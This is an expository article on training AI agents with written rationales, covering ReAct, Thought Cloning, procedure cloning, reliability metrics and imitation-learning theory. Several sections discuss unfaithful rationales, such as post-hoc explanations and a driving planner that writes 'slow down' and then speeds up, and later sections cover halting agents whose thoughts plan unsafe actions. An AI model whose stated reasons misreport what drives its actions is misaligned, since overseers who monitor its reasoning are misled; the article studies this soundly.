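# Training AI agents on step-by-step rationales: whether it makes them more reliable, and whether the rationales show what drives their actions

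## What a rationale is and how an agent is trained on one

An AI agent is a model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a web browser, a file system or a simulated kitchen, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Many current agents run on large language models, so their observations and actions are text. Developers often train agents by imitation. They collect records of an expert completing tasks and train the model to reproduce what the expert did. The record of one attempt is called a trajectory. Some trajectories contain only observations and actions, while others also include rationales, which are short texts that state a reason for the action at a particular step.

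An agent trained on rationales learns to write one before it acts. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) gives two reasons for training agents this way. Agents that think in language might cope better with new situations, and people who read the text could find faults, correct the agent or stop an unsafe plan before the agent carries it out. Neither benefit is guaranteed, which leaves three questions: whether training on rationales makes agents act better and more consistently, how anyone can check that a rationale is good, and whether the text an agent writes before acting reflects the computation that produces the action.

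### The agent loop

At each step the agent receives an observation. Its policy, written π, assigns a probability to every possible action given what has happened so far, and the agent takes one of these actions. The environment then returns a new observation, and this repeats until the task ends.

In one task from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the agent must put a clean lettuce on the dining table. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes a trajectory for this task in which a person typed thoughts between the actions. The table below shows three of its steps, with the first two columns paraphrased.

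| Observation | Rationale | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The dining table holds an apple, bread, a lettuce and other things. | I have found a lettuce. Next I need to take it. | take lettuce 1 from diningtable 1 |
| You pick up the lettuce. | I have the lettuce. Next I need to go to the sink and clean it. | go to sinkbasin 1 |
| You clean the lettuce. | The lettuce is clean. Next I need to put it on the dining table. | go to diningtable 1 |

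Not every action in the trajectory has a rationale. The agent cleans the lettuce between the second and third rows without giving one, because long tasks like this one include rationales only where they matter most. Action-only training uses the same trajectory with the middle column removed.

ReAct treats a rationale as another kind of action. If A is the set of ordinary actions and L is the set of all texts, the agent chooses from A ∪ L. Choosing a text changes only the context, which is the text the agent reads when it makes its next choice, and has no effect on the kitchen.

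Yao and colleagues first tested this format by prompting, with a few example trajectories in the model's input and no change to its weights. On 134 unseen ALFWorld games, their best prompt with thoughts reached 71% success, and their best prompt without thoughts reached 45%. That gap may have little to do with reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the performance came from the close similarity between the example tasks and the test task, not from the interleaving or content of the thoughts. Fine-tuning may also give different results from prompting. Of the formats Yao and colleagues compared on a question-answering benchmark, ReAct gave their two smaller models the worst results with prompting alone and the best results after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories.

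### Where the rationales come from

The ReAct annotators typed what they were thinking. Hu and Clune hoped to collect such thoughts at scale from online videos of people talking while they play a game or carry out a task, though they expected to have to filter out irrelevant speech, such as requests to subscribe to the channel.

Hu and Clune used a different source for their own experiments. BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and keys, comes with a hand-coded solver that keeps an internal list of subgoals. Hu and Clune turned that list into sentences such as "open red door to explore" and produced a million trajectories this way. These rationales are rare in that they describe what really produced the solver's actions, apart from some noise that the researchers added on purpose.

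A stronger language model can also write the text, or the agent's own model can. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the agent's own model. They ran the expert's action and several alternatives, then gave the model the outcomes and asked it to explain why the expert's choice was better. In one shopping task, the expert clicks on a $15 blue shirt, and the model explains that a $30 red shirt would exceed the $20 budget, while the blue one satisfies both style and price. The model wrote this explanation after the expert had chosen, so it played no part in the expert's choice. Such reasons might still influence the trained agent's choice, because that agent writes its reason before it acts.

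### The two training losses

Write o for everything the agent has read up to the current step, a for the expert's action and z for the rationale. Action-only training minimises

L(action only) = −Σ log π(a | o),

where the sum runs over all steps in the data. The loss is small when the model gives the expert's action a high probability. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.1 adds 2.30. Zhang and colleagues point to a known weakness of this loss: a small deviation can take the agent into situations that the expert never met, where errors compound.

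With rationales in the data, the model has to reproduce both texts:

L(rationale and action) = −Σ log π(z, a | o).

The model writes z first and a second, so the joint probability splits in two:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two terms. One rewards the model for writing the expert's rationale, and the other rewards it for choosing the expert's action after reading that rationale. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce example text token by token, so both terms are ordinary text prediction. If the rationale is fifty words long and the action is five, most of the training signal comes from the rationale.

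Hu and Clune use separate networks to generate the thought and the action, and the training loss gives the thought term twice the weight of the action term. Early in training, the action network receives the correct thoughts from the data. The researchers gradually replace these with thoughts generated by the first network, because no correct thoughts are available at test time.

In both designs, the second factor, π(a | z, o), conditions the action on the observation o as well as the rationale z, so nothing in the formula makes the action depend on the rationale. In the first row of the lettuce example, the observation already lists a lettuce on the table, so a model can predict "take lettuce" from the observation, the rationale, or both. As long as the two agree throughout the training data, each of these solutions can reach the same loss. The solutions behave differently only when someone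 makes the rationale and observation disagree, for instance by changing the rationale to say that the agent needs the tomato.

Training should push a model to use its rationale when the action is hard to work out from the observation and the rationale states the answer, because using the rationale then lowers the loss. For example, after thirty steps of searching, an agent has to work out from a long log which cupboards it has not yet opened. An agent may therefore rely on its rationales at some steps of a task but not at others.

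A stricter design would remove o from the second factor. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe such a design for self-driving, in which the scene determines a description, the description a justification, the justification a manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre alone determines the car's path. In that chain, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" has to produce a right turn. But the policies they train still have access to o, which is useful in practice because a phrase like "turn right" leaves out most of the information needed to make the turn.

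### Functional and faithful rationales

Foutter and colleagues distinguish two properties that are easy to run together. A functional rationale improves the action. A faithful rationale reflects the process that produced the action. An agent's text can have either property without the other:

- Functional and faithful: a driving agent writes that a fallen tree blocks its lane and that the next lane is clear, and it changes lanes because of those facts. Without the written reasoning it would have stopped behind the tree.
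- Functional but unfaithful: a household agent finds things faster when it writes first, because the text repeats which places it has yet to search. It also writes that it will start with the fridge because lettuce keeps best in the cold. In fact it starts there because most of its training trajectories did.
- Faithful but not functional: an agent writes that the lettuce must be in the fridge and goes there because of that sentence. The lettuce is on the table in front of it.
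- Neither: Foutter and colleagues inserted a cyclist into a driving scene. A planner that they had trained on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down, and then sped up.

The first three cases are constructed, and real agents are harder to classify. Foutter and colleagues, who came up with the tree example, propose erasing the tree from the image and checking whether the car now drives straight on. If it doesn't, the agent's stated reason did not matter. Passing the test proves less, because an agent that ignores its own text and reacts directly to the image would also pass. To find out whether the agent uses its text, an experimenter has to keep the image the same and change the text.

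The same researchers also compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts and makes those that earn more reward more likely. An annotator judged the written reasoning on 200 samples. The later version often predicted better paths even where its reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. Driving can therefore improve without any improvement in the written reasoning, though this does not show that the reasoning was useless.

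A rationale is a post-hoc rationalization when the model settles on its action first and the text only supplies a reason for it. Such a text can still be sensible, accurate about the scene and fully consistent with the action. Foutter and colleagues argue formally that a policy that computes its actions through its rationales must produce consistent ones, but that a policy can also write consistent rationales while bypassing them when it computes its actions. Checking for contradictions can therefore expose some unfaithful rationales, but it can't prove that a rationale is faithful.

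### Reliability and pass^k

Calling a rationale functional requires a measure of how well the agent acts. The usual measure, average success, does not show how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task, which matters to anyone who uses it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k to measure this. Pass^k is the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks, whereas the older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

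Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. Agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B has a 60% chance on every task. Agent B's chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that each task's success rate must be raised to the kth power before averaging across tasks. Raising the overall 60% to the eighth power would give 1.7% for both agents, which is badly wrong for A. If c of n recorded runs of a task succeed, the unbiased estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The simpler (c/n)^k is too high on average.

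Real agents fall between A and B. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the τ-bench retail tasks in a single run and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been around 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and mostly failed others. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that in practice they often are not.

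Reliability covers small changes to the task as well as repeated runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task and also reworded the instructions, injected tool faults and altered data formats. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the paper's overall reliability score rose only a little. Most models handled the faults and altered formats well, but many had trouble with reworded instructions.

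Training can change these measures separately. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks that *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced, with 20 runs per task. Average success rose in all five business areas, including from 48% to 62% in banking support, but the chance of at least one success in 20 runs hardly changed. Training most likely made the model repeat solutions it could already find occasionally, and added few new ones.

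Many studies report too little to show such a difference. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), studies often report only average single-attempt success, and too often they measure it from one run. This average can rise even as reliability falls. For example, if training gave Agent A a 70% chance of success on every task, its average would rise by ten points, but its pass^8 would fall from 60% to under 6%.

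## What learning theory predicts

If an agent chooses the right action 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single wrong action ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 61%. If rationales make each action slightly more accurate, they could make an agent much more reliable on long tasks. Real agents do not fit this arithmetic exactly, because they can often undo a mistake and because one mistake can make others more likely.

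### How errors compound

An agent trained by imitation learns only from situations that the expert reached. Let e be its error rate in those situations, and let each step of a task carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that over T steps the agent's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as eT². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the gap is this large for some problems.

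Until its first mistake, the agent is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so its chance of making that mistake is about e per step. Afterwards its training guarantees nothing, and it may act wrongly on every remaining step. In a task of T steps, the first mistake can therefore happen at any of the T steps, with probability about e at each, and can lead to up to T bad steps. With an error rate of 0.1% on a 50-step task, an agent that recovers from each mistake at once makes 0.05 bad steps on average, while one that never recovers makes about 1.3. For a 100-step task, the figures are 0.1 and 4.9.

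Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The agent first learns from expert trajectories. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation the agent reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The agent retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. If e is now the error rate in situations that the agent reaches, the extra cost is at most euT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards.

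The proof uses runs in which the agent controls the first part of a task and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes who chooses a single action. The two disagree with probability e on average, and a disagreement adds at most u to the loss. Moving the handover through all T steps turns the expert's run into the agent's run, and adds at most euT in total. Opening the wrong cupboard wastes a step or two, so u is small. Deleting the only copy of a file may ruin the whole task, in which case u is close to T and the bound is no better than before.

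Plain imitation may do better than the eT² bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the performance gap between the agent and the expert grows at most linearly with T if the agent trains with the logarithmic loss described in the previous section, uses the same network at every step, and imitates an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation. The proof considers whole trajectories. If a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in 10% of trajectories, each expert trajectory has a 10% chance of exposing it, however long the trajectory is. After n trajectories, the policies that still fit the data depart from the expert in a share of trajectories of order log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidates. Each of those trajectories loses at most T, so the performance gap is of order T·log|Π|/n.

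Under these assumptions, expert corrections bring no further improvement in the worst case. But the growth can still be quadratic if the expert acts randomly. The proof also assumes that the student could in principle copy the expert exactly, which is doubtful when a small model imitates a much larger one.

In experiments with language-model agents, corrections help. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let a student model start fixing a software bug, then switched to a stronger model at a random turn. They trained only on the stronger model's part of successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software issues, this beat imitating complete expert runs by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

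Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, mixed student and teacher turns within each run. Success on the same test rose from 22.9% with plain imitation to 27.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 23.4% to 29.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. They also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in situations the student itself reached. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while with corrections it stayed near 0.10.

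Rationales could reduce or increase these errors. A good rationale might lower e, including in situations the expert never reached. But as Lauffer and colleagues point out, an agent reads its own earlier thoughts at later steps, so those thoughts can also drift away from the training data. If an agent wrongly writes that cupboard 3 is empty, the remark may mislead it for the rest of the task.

### What written steps let a network compute

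A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations before it produces the next token, however long the input is. Some problems seem to need more, such as working out the final order of five cups after a long list of shuffles, where each shuffle acts on the result of the one before.

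Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit because each written token becomes an input to the next pass through the network. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much computational power this adds as the number of written tokens grows with the input length n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
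|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Only problems in L, a class that needs very little memory |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof for the last two rows, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each token it writes records one step of the machine, including the new internal state, the symbol written and the direction of movement along the tape. To carry out the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the current position, then retrieves the symbol last written there. It can therefore carry out t steps of computation by writing t tokens.

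*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly proves that T written tokens are enough for a transformer to solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on problems like the cups, especially for networks with few layers.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. The claim that transformers cannot solve the cups problem without written tokens depends on a standard but unproved conjecture about circuits. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰.

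For an agent, the limit applies to each decision, not to the whole task, because even an action-only agent's actions and the resulting observations stay in its context as tokens. It can sometimes also store intermediate results in the environment, for instance in a file. Rationales should therefore add computing power mainly at steps where choosing the next action takes a long calculation. A record of machine states in a private code would work as well as reasons written in English. Researchers have also tested, in robots, whether tokens with no content at all can help.

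### How many examples the steps save

A network that can compute something may still need a vast number of examples to learn it. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from final answers with learning from complete chains of thought. In the paper's model, a single unknown rule determines each next token from the text so far. Applying the rule T times gives a chain, and the last token is the answer. The learner is tested only on the answer, and the true rule is among the candidates it considers.

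The VC dimension D, a standard measure of the variety of the candidates, is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. If the training examples show only final answers, the number needed can grow in proportion to D·T, where T is the number of steps in the chain. If they show complete chains, a number proportional to D·log T is enough. For 1,000 steps, log T is about 7.

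Chains can reduce the number of examples needed because each one shows T applications of the same rule. With m chains, the learner sees what the rule produced on mT inputs. The number of different ways the candidate rules can behave on those inputs grows no faster than about (mT)^D. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of that count, so it depends on T only through log T. If there are finitely many candidates, the logarithm of their number bounds the examples needed with or without chains, so this guaranteed advantage disappears. Chains may still make it much quicker to find the right candidate.

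Joshi and colleagues' bound does not depend on how informative the steps are. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, define a quantity that does. Call a candidate h bad if its final answers are wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. An example eliminates h if h gets either the answer or any of the steps wrong. The chain-of-thought information is the smallest value, over all bad candidates, of

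−log P(h matches both the steps and the answer).

Write I for this value. A bad candidate survives one example with probability at most exp(−I), and m independent examples with probability at most exp(−mI). With N candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N·exp(−mI). To keep this chance below δ, the learner needs

m = (log N + log(1/δ)) / I

examples. With answers alone, ε replaces I in the formula. Say there are a million candidates, ε is 1% and δ is 5%. Answers alone then take about 1,700 examples. If every bad candidate also gets some step wrong on half of all inputs, I is at least log 2, or 0.69, and 25 examples are enough.

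I is never smaller than ε, so training on steps cannot hurt under these assumptions, but it may not help if the steps are independent of the answer. It can hurt if no candidate fits the data. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some candidates match every answer but none ever matches the steps. All candidates then do equally badly on complete chains, so training on chains cannot identify the good ones, whereas training on answers alone could.

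The saving also varies widely between tasks. In simulations with small finite-state machines reading ten symbols, the theory predicted a 600-fold saving, and the measured saving was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. On a task built from repeated threshold calculations, the predicted saving was about 6-fold and the measured saving about 5-fold. For the finite-state machines, most of the information came from the early part of the chain.

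Some of this work evaluates the chain as well as the answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), which adopts Joshi and colleagues' framework, counts an output as wrong if any token in the chain is wrong. This standard is too strict for most agents, because an agent can word a rationale in many ways and still take the same action.

### Whether each step needs its own score

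Showing a learner the steps is different from grading them. In reinforcement learning, the feedback can be a score for each step (process supervision) or one score for the whole attempt (outcome supervision), and the training data contain the steps in both cases. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, for learning from a fixed dataset, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps.

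Their method recovers step scores from the totals. It looks for a function r that gives a score to each action a in each situation s, such that the scores along every recorded trajectory add up as closely as possible to its total R:

minimise Σ ( r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) − R )².

The agent then trains on r as if someone had graded each step.

The danger is that errors in r cancel out. It might overrate one route to the sink by 0.3 and underrate a later action by 0.3, and the total would still be right. The central lemma limits how often this can happen. Suppose many recorded trajectories pass through the sink, and what happens afterwards does not depend on how the agent got there. Each route to the sink then occurs with many different continuations. If the error varied between routes, it could not cancel against all the continuations, and some totals would be wrong. The error before the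 sink must therefore be nearly the same for every common route, and similar reasoning applies after it. So the data must cover the situations and actions that a new policy will meet, but not its complete trajectories, which can be exponentially more numerous.

This guarantee is weak for language agents. If the situation includes everything the agent has read and written, two different trajectories never reach the same situation. Covering all situations then means covering complete trajectories, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge for models that generate text token by token. The polynomial factors can also be large, since the number of examples in their bound grows with the cube of the number of steps, a factor of 125,000 for 50 steps.

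The comparison between outcome scores and step scores also changes when an agent has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d parameters. The number of attempts the agent needs grows exponentially in d with outcome scores, but only as d² with step scores. Theory alone therefore does not settle whether process reward models, which score single steps, are worth the resources they require.

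### Where agent rationales depart from the assumptions

In Joshi and colleagues' theoretical model, the steps are correct and the same rule produces both the steps and the answer. Hu and Clune's BabyAI data come close to meeting these conditions, because the sentences describe the subgoals that the solver used. Most agent data do not come close. When an AI model explains an expert's action afterwards, many explanations fit the same action, some of them may be false, and the action need not follow from any of them.

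The trained agent may also be unable to reproduce the explanations. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model that writes them has already seen what each action led to, but the agent has to write its reason before it acts. Altabaa and colleagues find that training on steps can do harm in a similar case.

Even a reason written after the action can help an agent learn, provided it helps to separate good policies from bad ones. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping example, the expert's click on the blue shirt fits several rules, such as "choose blue" and "stay within the budget". The explanation that the red shirt was too expensive favours the second rule. The rationale "I have found a lettuce. Next I need to take it" helps little if every plausible policy would take the lettuce anyway.

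Neither the training loss nor the results on sample complexity require the trained model to use its rationale. Training on rationales can therefore reduce the number of examples an agent needs, even if the rationales it later writes do not influence its actions. The main exception is a decision that takes more serial computation than the network can do in one pass. An agent can get such decisions right consistently only if it uses what it has written.

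## Agents trained with and without rationales

To choose the first move in a large maze, an agent may have to work out the whole route, which can take more serial computation than a network can do in one pass. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate a program that solves mazes by search. Some were trained only on the program's moves, and others also on the search that produced each move. Later studies compared agents trained on the same tasks and expert actions, with and without rationales in English.

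### Imitating a search

The program uses breadth-first search. It explores outwards from the agent's position, one layer of squares at a time, until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back to find the first move. Each time the search expanded, Yang and colleagues took a snapshot in the form of a grid, which records the squares the search has visited, the move that led to each of them, and the squares that lie on the route back.

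Write s for the maze, a for the move and x₀ to x_L for the snapshots. Procedure cloning teaches a network to predict each snapshot from the one before, and the move from the last one:

p(a, x | s) = p(x₀ | s) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(x_L | x_{L−1}) · p(a | x_L).

The maze can influence the move only through the intermediate steps, as in the strict chain that Foutter and colleagues describe for self-driving. At test time, the network runs without the original search program. It generates one snapshot after another until the agent's square is marked as part of the route back, and the agent then makes the move recorded there.

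The researchers trained the networks on 5 to 40 mazes and tested them on ten new layouts. In new 32-by-32 mazes, the action-only network never reached the goal, although it nearly always did in the mazes it had trained on. Procedure cloning achieved 100% accuracy on unseen mazes.

Another network learned to predict the same snapshots as a side task, but did not use them to choose its move. It beat the action-only network in 16-by-16 mazes but not in larger ones. This network had the same information during training, so the information alone cannot explain the success of procedure cloning. To beat the action-only network in the larger mazes, a network had to carry out the search before it moved.

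The recorded steps can also be much simpler. In one simulated task, two robot arms swept particles into bowls, and the only intermediate step was to predict the coordinates of the arms' next target. Procedure cloning got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. In five small video games, the network first predicted a planning program's target position, then the moves leading there in reverse order. Procedure cloning outscored action-only imitation in every game, including versions with random disturbances or rising difficulty that were absent from training.

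### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune applied the same idea with thoughts in English. Their BabyAI agent sees at most a 7-by-7 area of a 27-by-27 world with nine rooms, and a mission can take hundreds of steps. Its thought network receives the mission, the observations so far and its own earlier thoughts. Its action network receives the mission, the observations so far and the current thought. Unlike the network in the maze experiment, the action network could in principle ignore the thought.

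Thought Cloning uses a larger network than the action-only baseline and learns from extra text. Hu and Clune therefore tested larger action-only networks and gave some of them twice as many episodes. The table shows average success over five training runs.

| Training | Parameters | Episodes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Actions only, more data | 20.6 million | 2 million | 91.4% |
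| Actions only, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million | 91.9% |
| Actions only, larger network and more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning network, no thoughts in the data | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million | 96.2% |

Training on thoughts cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 7.3% for the best action-only network to 3.8%. The 65.5% result is a weaker comparison because it mainly shows that the two-part network is hard to train when its first part has no example thoughts to learn from.

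Thought Cloning also learned much faster. The action-only agent needed orders of magnitude more training to match Thought Cloning's early results. Some of this difference may come from the learning rate, which Hu and Clune set ten times higher for Thought Cloning than for the action-only agent. The action-only agent's settings were similar to those used in earlier BabyAI work.

They then tested both agents on missions that were longer or more complex than nearly all of those in the training data. Thought Cloning's advantage grew as the missions got further from the training data. Thought Cloning stayed ahead at almost every difficulty level even after both agents had trained on the harder missions.

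When the researchers replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions. The action network therefore uses the thoughts, and most of the agent's failures come from wrong thoughts. The agent also stated almost every action other than navigation before taking it, including on missions unlike those in training.

An early version of Hu and Clune's agent shows how rationales can make an agent less reliable. They had trained its action network only on correct thoughts, so the agent had no practice in recovering from a wrong one. In one test it adopted a mistaken plan to pick up a blue box at step 53 and stuck to it until the episode ended at step 2,880. Imitation theory predicts that errors will compound when an agent meets unfamiliar input, but here that input was the agent's own text. Switching abruptly from correct thoughts to the agent's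 own produced nonsense such as "pickup door door". The final version switched gradually, which solved both problems.

### Language models and tool use

The rationales used to train language-model agents often have to come from another model. For *AGENTBANK*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected 51,287 trajectories from 16 kinds of task, including web shopping, mathematics, programming and household games. For most tasks, they first obtained a correct sequence of actions and then asked GPT-3.5 to explain each action. They trained three base models on this data with and without the explanations, and tested the resulting models on nine tasks from the collection and five new ones.

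| Base model | Trained tasks, actions only | Trained tasks, with rationales | New tasks, actions only | New tasks, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.2 | 41.6 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5 | 45.2 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.6 | 45.4 | 31.8 | 36.1 |

The rationales changed the average score by less than two points on the tasks the agents were trained on, and added 2.5 to 6.7 points on new tasks. The new tasks had 100 to 460 test items each, so by a rough calculation, chance alone could easily shift the gain by about two points. Mistral's gain could therefore be noise, while Llama-2's is probably real.

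Training on actions alone also improved performance on new tasks. Llama-2 scored 5.5 on these tasks before this training, gained 17.3 points when trained without rationales, and gained 6.7 more when rationales were included. Some of the first gain may come from the general instructions and programming examples that Song and colleagues mixed into the training data.

The effect was much larger in an experiment in *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A strong model solved thousands of tasks in apps simulated by a language model, which kept track of changes such as items removed from a shopping cart. The 13,506 trajectories contain the reasoning that the strong model wrote before each action, not explanations added later. The researchers made a second version of the data with all of this reasoning deleted and an empty thinking block left at each step, then trained Qwen3.5-9B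 in the same way on each version.

They tested the agents on two benchmarks whose apps did not appear in the training data. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and OfficeBench covers office work with documents, calendars and email. The scores below are percentages of tasks completed, averaged over eight runs.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | OfficeBench, two apps | OfficeBench, three apps |
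|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 15.4 | 68.6 | 46.4 |
| Reasoning removed | 56.1 | 44.9 | 65.2 | 42.3 |
| Reasoning kept | 74.5 | 65.4 | 79.2 | 60.0 |

Removing the reasoning from the training data lowered scores by 14.0 to 20.5 points, and by more on the harder half of each benchmark. On AppWorld, training on actions alone still produced about three-fifths of the total improvement. On OfficeBench, it left the agent slightly worse than before training, although that drop is about as large as the usual variation between runs.

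The empty blocks train the model to act without thinking first, so if it could already reason usefully about office tasks, they may also have suppressed that ability. The 14 to 20 points would then include the effect of losing that ability as well as the benefit of learning from the strong model's reasoning. A third version, trained on the same actions but still prompted to reason at test time, would help to separate the two effects.

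In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve machine-learning programs. Each agent starts with a working script, then edits and runs it to try to raise its score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on nine such problems, by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. One version had to write its thoughts before each action, and the other wrote only the action.

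The thoughts helped on all 12 problems for which the paper lists results, though on some only by a fraction of a point. The average improvement over the starting script rose from 9.5% to 18.0% on three problems from the training set, and from 4.1% to 9.6% on nine new problems. Two image problems account for much of the gain. The improvement rose from 13.0% to 33.8% on CIFAR-10 image classification, which was in the training set, and from 28.7% to 52.4% on cleaning up scanned documents, which was new.

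Besides giving reasons for its actions, the agent uses these thoughts at each step to interpret the last result, update a research plan, and mark which of its claims are confirmed and which are guesses. The plan carries over from step to step, so some of the benefit may come from keeping good notes. An agent that wrote down only its test results might get much of that benefit.

### Agents that use screens

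Most datasets for training agents that operate phones and computers through the screen contain short rationales or none, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026). *GUI-Libra* used three OpenAI models to write the missing reasoning and found that its quality varied substantially between models. A weak result from training on rationales may therefore be due to the model that wrote them, so one such result is little evidence against rationales in general.

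*Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) reports mixed results. The researchers measured how many points of accuracy agents gained from prior information that may be unreliable. They compared ordinary training on actions with two kinds of reasoning. The fuller kind explicitly trains agents to judge whether the prior information is reliable, and the partial kind leaves this out. The table shows average gains over three datasets, with test tasks similar to the training tasks.

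| Model | No further training | Actions only | Partial reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.83 | 2.54 | 5.79 | 8.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.00 | 5.55 | 4.22 | 7.95 |

Partial reasoning helped the smaller model on average but was worse than actions alone for the larger one. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, it beat action-only training in three and lost in three, while full reasoning beat action-only training in all six. Full reasoning probably helps more because it addresses the hard part of the task, deciding whether to trust the prior information. The researchers measured each agent's gain against its own accuracy without that information, so these figures do not show which agent completed the most tasks.

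Learning to reason can also weaken other skills. In *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (2025), reinforcement learning that focused only on reasoning about the steps of a task made an agent worse at finding the right element on the screen. A broader mix of training reduced this effect. An agent with this problem may correctly plan to press "Save" but tap the wrong button, and its average success rate might not reveal why it failed. The experiment did not compare training on the same data with and without rationales.

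### Reasons for rules

A model can also learn rules of conduct from rationales. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. An agent, for example, might learn to leave other people's files alone because someone may still need them.

Reasons could help here in the same way as in the shopping example. Suppose the expert declines to delete a colleague's file in every training example. These examples fit both the rule "never delete anything" and the rule "check whether anyone needs the file before deleting it". The expert's stated reason supports the second rule, which would let the agent clear out its own temporary files.

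To test this, researchers could train two agents on identical actions, give only one the reasons, and then present both with cases the examples did not cover. The rationales in the comparisons by Song, Liu and Lee and their colleagues mostly concern how to complete a task. Better task performance does not show that an agent will keep to a rule when breaking it would make the task easier.

After training an agent, Hu and Clune declared certain behaviour unsafe, such as touching red objects or picking up balls. They did not teach the agent these rules, but stopped it whenever its thoughts included a plan to break one. This prevented nearly all of the unsafe behaviour, even when the mission required the agent to pick up a forbidden object. The method depends on being able to predict the agent's actions from its thoughts, which was almost always possible in BabyAI.

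### Familiar tasks and new ones

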